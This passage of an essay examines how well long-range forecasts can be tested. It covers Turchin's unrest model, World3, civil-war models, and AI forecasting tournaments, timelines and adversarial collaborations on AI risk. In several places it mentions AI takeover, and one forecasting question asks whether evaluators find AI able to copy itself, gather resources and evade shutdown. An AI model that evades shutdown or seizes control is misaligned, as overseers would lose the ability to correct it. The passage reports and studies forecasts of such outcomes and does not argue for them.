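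Other parts of the record are less impressive. The 2010 forecast did not say how to measure instability, and peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. Only the United States and Britain had fully developed models, yet unrest followed a similar course in all five countries. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that modern countries are too closely connected to count as independent cases. A shared cause, such as the financial crisis of 2008, might explain the rise just as well as each country's wages and elites do. American violence had also peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so someone could have predicted trouble around 2020 by adding 50 years to the last peak, without knowing anything about Ψ. The likelihood ratio between the theory and that rule of thumb is close to 1.

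Turchin and Korotayev reply that most of the support for the theory comes from the past. They list about twenty crises, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and argue that correctly "predicting" events unknown to the theory's creators is a fair test. The test is fair if researchers also include societies where the pressure built up and no crisis followed. Their list includes only crises, so it has the same selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings found in research on early warning signals.

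In January 2017, Turchin's *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* replaced the vague wording with two numerical thresholds. It predicted that the United States would have more than 100 deadly events in five years and more than five deaths per million people over the same period. Turchin wrote that the theory would be wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025. Researchers can check both against Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, part of a collection of historical data that Turchin helped found.

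| Measure over five years | Turchin's threshold | January 2021 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly events | more than 100 | 97 |
| Deaths per million people | more than 5 | about 1 |

Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, reports that the latest five-year count had just passed 100 and declares the prediction fulfilled. He doesn't mention the threshold for deaths, which the United States missed by a wide margin. In 2017 he warned that medicine now saves many people who would once have died of gunshot wounds. That would explain the whole gap only if doctors had saved about four in five of the people who would otherwise have died.

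The count of events also supports the theory less than it seems to. The theory is about collective violence, but 91 of the 97 events were attacks by one or a few people, and only six were riots or lynchings. Many were shootings at schools and workplaces. A reader commenting on the 2017 post estimated that such rampages alone, at the rate at that time, would supply about 70 events every five years. The list, which Seshat describes as a work in progress, also seems to include one shooting in Jacksonville, Florida, twice, which matters because the total only just passes the threshold. The libertarian Cato Institute counted only killings meant to advance a political or similar cause, and found no increase between 1975 and 2025.

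Turchin's theory narrowly passed one test and failed the other under the rule he set in 2017. Anyone can check this because he gave numbers and a date, which most grand theorists never do.

### Scenarios that had not yet parted

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a bestseller commissioned by the Club of Rome, used a computer model called World3 to simulate what would happen if economic growth continued. The model links population, food, industry, resources and pollution. In its best-known scenario, growth stops around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030. The economist Robert Solow objected that the model had no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find substitutes.

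Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with real data.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run short | Between the others |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | Joint closest |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptional innovation | Moderate decline | Joint closest |
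| Stabilised world | The same innovation and new social priorities | Welfare stays high | Least close |

The data were fairly close to all four scenarios. Herrington explains in *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021) that the data could not separate the two best-fitting scenarios because they diverge mainly after 2020. One leads to collapse and the other doesn't, so the likelihood ratio on whether collapse will come, the question readers care about most, was roughly 1.

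The test was also lenient. Herrington allowed a scenario to miss the actual level of a variable by 20% and its rate of change by 50%. If food per person actually rose by 10% in five years, a scenario in which it rose by 5% or 15% would pass on the rate of change. Some variables had several real-world measures, and only one of them had to match. Where the units differed, Herrington scaled the data to match the model in 1990, the year to which its creators had last recalibrated it. The policies in the stabilised-world scenario begin only in 2002, so it had had less than two decades to diverge from the others.

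Defenders of the book are right that critics have often misread it. It did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, and the turning points in all its scenarios come after 2000. Defenders also say the scenarios were meant to explain how the system behaves, not to predict exact values. If so, it is hard to see how the close match can be, as Herrington puts it, "a testament to the accuracy of World3".

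The expected cause of collapse has changed as well. Comparisons up to 2014 found the world closest to the scenario in which resources run short. When fossil fuels turned out to be more plentiful than the model had assumed, attention moved to pollution. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) refitted the model to newer data and again found overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, though most variables peaked higher and a few years later than before. Adjusting a model to new evidence is reasonable, but every adjustment that moves the peak later also postpones the test. The next few years should be much more informative than the last fifty, because the scenarios now diverge.

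### Blank entries and significant causes

Large historical databases let researchers test a theory on hundreds of societies, but the result can depend on how they fill gaps in the data. According to one theory, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers cooperate, and so made large societies possible. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues tested this theory with Seshat data on 414 societies over 10,000 years. They reported in *Nature* that moralizing gods tended to appear after societies had become large.

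In most of the data, nobody knew whether people believed in moralizing gods, and the analysis treated these blanks as evidence that they didn't. But writing usually appears in large societies, so early beliefs may have gone unrecorded. Suppose a society grew large in the year 1000, began to write in 1200, and mentioned a moralizing god in its first texts. Treating the blank centuries as "no such god" puts the belief 200 years after the growth, but if they are treated as "unknown", it could have come long before. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the published result depended on this choice. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021, though they continued to defend its conclusion with revised data.

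Even careful statistical work can explain the past without predicting much. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value*, Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke (2010) examined two leading models of civil war. When they fitted the models to part of the data and predicted the rest, some statistically significant causes added little or nothing to the predictions. One model also gave no outbreak a probability above 50%, even in the data used to fit it. This is a less serious problem, because a civil war began in fewer than 2% of the cases, and even a good model of a rare event may never give a probability that high.

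For example, in a large dataset, a factor that raises the yearly risk of war from 1% to 2% may be highly statistically significant. But someone who predicted a war in every year that factor was present would be wrong 98 times out of 100.

### A regularity that held up better

The demographic transition has done better than any of these theories. As countries develop, death rates fall first, population grows quickly, and later birth rates fall too. Suppose a country has 40 births and 35 deaths a year per thousand people, so it grows by 0.5% a year. If deaths drop to 15, growth rises to 2.5% and the population doubles in about 28 years. If births then fall to 15, growth stops.

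Demographers described this pattern between the 1920s and the 1940s, based mostly on Europe and its former settler colonies. It then appeared in countries the original theory was not based on, including Brazil, Iran and Bangladesh, which differ greatly in religion, income and government. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1950s and now have fewer than two and a half. No country that has completed the change has gone back to five or six children per woman.

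Demographic transition theory did not predict everything. French birth rates began to fall before the country industrialised, and a large Princeton study of Europe found no level of development at which the decline reliably began. Many demographers expected births and deaths to end up roughly equal, but in dozens of countries births have fallen well below the level needed to replace the population.

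The core of the theory probably survived for three reasons. Researchers can count births and deaths without arguing about definitions. The mechanism works through decisions in millions of households, so no single leader or accident can reverse it. Most importantly, researchers could test the theory again on later countries, although these countries learned from one another and so were not fully independent. The countries converged, with early conditions affecting the timing of the change much more than its outcome.

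New Security Beat reports that countries with youthful populations have been less likely to earn Freedom House's "Free" rating, and more likely to lose it if they did, with exceptions among very small states. Before the Arab uprisings of 2011, the political demographer Richard Cincotta used this pattern to forecast that at least one North African country would become "Free" by 2020. The forecast came true in 2015, when Freedom House rated Tunisia "Free", but Tunisia lost that rating in 2022.

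### Gradual disempowerment and normal technology

The same faults appear in accounts of AI that make opposing predictions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as economies and governments stop depending on them, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly under human control.

Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". This is open to Popper's objection, because those trends may depend on attitudes that AI will change. According to Jedlička, people who feel AI threatens their freedom may resist it, while others may become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their jobs, and the two groups may come into conflict. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. He suggests that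 the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such system exists.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but they don't amount to a rival forecast, and Jedlička doesn't claim that they do. He says that such an upheaval might or might not stop AI progress, and that a suppressed revolt might strengthen those already in power. He also says that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest broke out. His account is therefore compatible with both twenty quiet years and a revolution next spring. His historical examples have the same weakness as Turchin's list of crises. They include the Luddites and the readers of Reformation pamphlets, who rose up, but omit the many groups that accepted a new technology without much protest.

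Kulveit and colleagues don't give a date either, and "influence" is almost as vague as Fukuyama's "final form". Their comparison with states that depend on oil revenue would be more convincing if it addressed Norway, which became rich from oil and remained a responsive democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters and that the same pressure can have different results.

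On the other side, the term "normal technology" is broad enough to include electricity, which eventually transformed nearly every factory and home. If AI remade one industry in two years, Narayanan and Kapoor could point to all the industries where it had not. A slow start also gives little support to their expectation that change will take decades, because someone who expects a sudden acceleration once AI automates research would predict much the same start. The World3 scenarios similarly ran close together before 2020.

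Both camps could do what Turchin did in 2017, and then report every threshold they had set. The distinctive claim of gradual disempowerment is that governments would respond less to their citizens after labour's share of income fell. A fall in that share would not be enough evidence for the claim, because it could also happen while people kept control. If labour's share fell from 60% to 45% over 15 years and voters still won higher taxes on AI profits and larger public benefits, that would count heavily against the claim.

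Such a forecast would have to be conditional, since publishing it might help prevent what it describes. Turchin joked to his readers in 2017 that his forecast would no longer hold if they saw him testifying before Congress. A forecaster could make this a proper condition by listing in advance the laws or reforms that would cancel the prediction, so that nobody could add to the list after the prediction failed.

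## The record of long-range forecasts

Forecasters who attach a probability and a date to each claim can build a track record. Nobody can yet score a forecast about the year 3000, so anyone judging how far to trust such forecasts has to start with forecasts whose dates have passed.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but gave no standard of reliability. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether that means thousands of people or billions.

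Other forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, which are needed to judge how well they did. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for a forecaster who was 50% sure of each, but a poor one for a forecaster who was 90% sure.

Researchers also struggle to tell how difficult the old questions were. Anyone could have predicted, for example, that the world's population would still exceed five billion in ten years. To measure skill, they need to know how well a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend continues, would have done on the same questions, and they can rarely work this out afterwards. Few of the old studies included a plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser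 found no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems, though he thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

For the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities of specific political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On changes of leader, government policy and the economy, they also had trouble beating a rule that assumed events would keep happening at their usual rate. The experts did beat random guessing, although commentators often claim they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people describe it.

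Tetlock had also collected forecasts for 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

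They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
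|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the actual base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups still beat it at 10 and 25 years. The specialists did much better than the others on nuclear weapons but no better on borders.

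The specialists scored well because they distinguished between countries, not because they gave every country a high probability. Over 25 years they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did go nuclear, average chances of 71% to 75%, while non-specialists gave them 51% to 54%. They also gave lower probabilities than non-specialists to most of the countries that did not go nuclear. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that some subjects have more regular causes than others. Building a bomb requires known materials, skills and motives, whereas borders change for too many different local reasons. If this explanation is right, an AI takeover or a permanent world government should be even harder to forecast, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

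This is real but limited evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The whole result depends on three countries acquiring nuclear weapons, and the specialists had also given Iran, which did not acquire them, a 52% chance.

The same forecasters' scores show how an uneventful period can favour people who expect little to happen. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of no war in those 25 years was about 28%, so the absence of war favours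 the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 3.6.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments. For four months they made forecasts, read each other's arguments and revised their answers.

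For questions beyond 2030, the organisers could not wait for the outcomes, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, hoping that people who are good at this are also good at predicting events. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, participants who scored well on this measure tended to see less risk. But superforecasters scored higher by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and this is a different skill from predicting what will happen in 2100.

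The typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for good arguments. Worried and sceptical forecasters worked together in a later project, but the two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

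The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.03 in the superforecasters' favor, which is too small to show which group forecast better. The probabilities may also be unreliable. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the institute's research director acknowledges that researchers don't know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events.

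### What had come due by 2025

The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
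|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 in favour of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the four surprises were independent, but all of them happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

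The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Expecting technology to advance quickly made people more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

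Individual forecasters from both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly better than extending the trend.

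Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, from AI or anything else. With at most 169 people answering each question, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 would have been hard to distinguish from zero, so a weak link may exist. But these results don't support the claim that better forecasters give higher estimates of risk, or that they give lower ones.

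The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't.

### A model that depended on one number

The best-known calculation of when transformative AI would arrive also gave too late a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation training such a system would take by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given falling prices for computing, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

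Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that Cotra had come close on both prices and budgets, which meant she had roughly foreseen the huge spending on data centres. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually became about 200% more efficient, or tripled. After five years, efficiency would have grown 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the actual rate.

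The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can shift a forecast by several years. Suppose a goal requires a million times more effective computation than anyone has today, and spending and cheaper hardware together triple the supply each year. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 30% a year, it takes about ten years to reach the goal. If it also triples each year, it takes a little over six.

Cotra took her figure mostly from a single study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition program. Efficiency was improving slowly on that task because researchers had already found the easy gains, while large gains were still possible on the hardest tasks. She also rounded the figure down, and said openly that she trusted this estimate least. Some smaller errors happened to push in the same direction. One early critic had warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two such guesses, though he expected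 the main problem to be the price of hardware.

Forecasts of runaway progress in AI software are similarly vulnerable to errors in r, the returns to research. A forecaster who misjudges r could be wrong about whether progress will run away, even if nearly everything else in the forecast is right.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Unusually for scenario writers, Kokotajlo and colleagues filled *AI 2027* with dated numbers and then graded their own predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a measure takes ten months to advance as far as it does in 6.5 months of the scenario.

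The overall score depends on how one combines the measures. The graders averaged within categories, such as computing power and company finances, and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. They sensibly preferred this method because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. But averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

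The scenario puts its "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, in 2027. Simple extrapolation from a pace of 65% moves it to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The worst score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI software research. The forecasters later decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they thought at the time, so their estimate for the end of that year only just reached their original starting point. The score therefore does not mean that the speed-up grew at a sixth of the expected rate.

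By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90%. The forecasters had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so this was not quite the same test. They also reported misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened, and leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described.

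In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the lead at five months. They relied on a new estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

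The earlier grades were based on how far many measures had advanced since 2025, whereas the November comparison was based on how much AI was speeding up progress at one company at the time. The two results can differ, just as a driver who has covered only 80% of the planned distance may still be driving faster than planned. The new figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and near the bottom of that range much or all of the five-month lead could disappear.

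The forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. During 2025 they moved them later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, he and his co-authors all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but anyone scoring them later will have to score each dated version. Otherwise, their whole record will be judged by the last revision before the event.

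### A schedule is not an outcome

A score for pace tests the claim that the deciding period will come at a stated time, and it bears on the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change. It does not test whether the result would be permanent. Suppose two readers both accept the scenario up to the machines taking control, but one thinks the machines would rule forever and the other thinks people would regain control within a century. They give the same probability to every benchmark score and revenue figure before the takeover, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1 whether the pace turns out to be 65% or 110%.

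A less prominent result in the February grading is more relevant to which early conditions matter. The graders found a real lead of at most about two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. If the lead is that small, a company that pauses alone will soon be overtaken, so its decision is less likely to settle the outcome.

### How large a record would be enough

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a 5% chance, a second gives each a 10% chance, and the first is right. A typical question favours the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.017. Around 180 independent questions would be needed to reach a likelihood ratio of 20, which would raise belief in the better forecaster from 50% to 95%. Fewer questions are needed when the forecasts differ more. If they were 10% and 50%, and 10% was right, about eight questions would be enough.

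However, questions about the same period of history are not independent, since one war or one invention can change many of the answers. If the correlation between any two answers is 0.1, then n questions carry about as much information as

n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1))

independent ones, which is never more than ten, however many people ask. To get the equivalent of 180 independent questions, researchers would need at least 18 separate periods. With 25-year questions that would take 450 years, and with 100-year questions, 1,800 years.

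Researchers could instead try to extrapolate from shorter forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to a century. On that curve, the nuclear specialists still do better after 100 years than someone who always answers 50%, while forecasts about borders become no better than that soon after 50 years. But always answering 50% is a very weak benchmark when change is rare. On the 25-year nuclear questions it would have scored 0.25, while predicting that no country would acquire nuclear weapons scored 0.12 (lower is better). Three horizons are also too few to establish whether the curve keeps its shape for another 75 years.

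A record that directly tested permanence would have to be larger still. Suppose that every institution of some kind has the same small chance of failing each year. To be 95% confident that such an institution has at least a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, observers would need to see about 28,400 combined years of operation without a failure, such as 284 institutions that each survived a century. The institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe do not exist yet, and if one of them came to dominate the world, there would be only one to observe.

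Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of a nuclear war by 2097. The nuclear specialists' average was 40% and everyone else's was 42%, so neither outcome will help much in deciding which group to trust.

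## Attempts by opposing camps to name a deciding observation

Rival forecasters could avoid a long wait by agreeing in advance on what would change their minds. Psychologists call this *adversarial collaboration*: people who disagree learn to state each other's case fairly and then choose a test together. Both sides of the argument about AI have tried versions of it since 2023.

### Twenty-two people and 250 ideas

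AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never encountered the best arguments for concern. So the Forecasting Research Institute brought a smaller group together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published a journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

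The institute chose the two camps because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Eleven sceptics came from the tournament. Nine were superforecasters, and all eleven had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

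In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues posted in 2024, every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or below $1 trillion of yearly output, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count. One reader objected to the emphasis on extinction, which he thought perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

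The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued online, met in pairs on video calls, and by the end could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

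Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a complicated answer.

### What an answer is worth

The more useful part of the project was the search for *cruxes*, events observable by 2030 that would change the forecasters' estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned the best into 33 questions that each forecaster answered in about ten minutes and four that took about an hour.

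For each question, forecasters gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't, since the weighted average of the two must equal the forecaster's original estimate. For example, if someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, gives the event a 50% chance, and would raise the risk to 30% if it occurred, they must lower the risk to 10% if it doesn't.

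The *value of information* is the amount by which the forecaster expects the answer to improve their accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −log₁₀ of the probability they gave to what actually happened. With a forecast of 20%, the expected penalty is

0.2 × 0.699 + 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.217.

The same calculation gives 0.265 for a forecast of 30% and 0.141 for one of 10%, which average 0.203. The crux is therefore worth 0.217 − 0.203 = 0.014. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole penalty of 0.217, so the crux is worth about 6.5% as much.

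Most people would consider a crux important if it left them at either 10% or 30%, yet such a crux scores only 6.5% of the maximum. The best questions in the study scored about as high, with the most informative question reaching 5.3% for the typical concerned participant and 9.5% for the typical sceptic. The most informative question often differed from person to person, and no question resolving by 2030 had a median score above 2.5% in either camp.

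The sceptics' estimates were low, so they could assign only a small chance to raising them a lot. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
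| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

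(Every figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average back to 25% and 0.1%. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

The most informative question for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably think participants treated such a change as a sign that persuasive evidence would have appeared by 2030. But the question is nearly empty as a crux because it doesn't specify what that evidence would be. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the typical sceptic wouldn't change their view at all.

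The median member of each camp thought several commonly debated questions had no value as evidence about catastrophe. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles on its own, and whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems. Participants had spent only ten minutes on each question, and some questions were poorly worded. Still, neither camp expected the next few years of economic statistics to settle the argument about catastrophe.

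An observation can separate two camps without helping to resolve their dispute, as a question about 2070 shows. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would by then have jumped at least 15% above its previous record in a single year, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. If the jump happened, it would favour the concerned group's view of growth by a likelihood ratio of about 21. Yet of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought less likely. Some argued that only well-controlled AI could be so productive, while others saw productive AI as a step towards dangerous AI. Learning the answer would, on average, have pushed the camps further apart.

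Better questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the questions due in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. However, only eight superforecasters rated the questions.

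### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

The question most likely to bring the camps together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

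Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic scale they used to rank questions, the answer would close 5.35% of the gap.

The arithmetic also explains why the figure is so low. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's future estimate must average 22.9%, the same as today. The gap can shrink on average only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. If they had agreed on its chance, the expected gap in percentage points could not have shrunk, however dramatic the finding. Another pair disagreed much more about the same question, with Riley, who was concerned, putting the chance of the finding at 55% and Flint, a sceptic, at 1%. For them the answer would close about 23% of the gap.

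A crux can bring two camps together only if they already disagree about it. If both camps expect the same events until 2030, they can still learn a great deal by then, but they shouldn't expect their views to end up closer.

The two camps disagreed mostly about the longer term. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected it to take much longer to develop robots, adopt AI and automate the last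 few human tasks, and many doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in outlook that had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that many things would have to go wrong in sequence for humanity to die out. The concerned participants started from the observation that many large mammals died out when humans arrived, and argued that humanity's survival would depend on a long chain of things going right. Each camp distrusted the other's starting point, and no event before 2030 was likely to show which was better.

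These conditional forecasts may not be very reliable. Participants twice estimated the risk of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the later one much worse. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, which was lower than their estimate before considering the scenario. Perhaps they had begun to consider how governments would respond. Some also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but then lowered those estimates during the project because of new policies.

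### A workshop that failed to find a dispute

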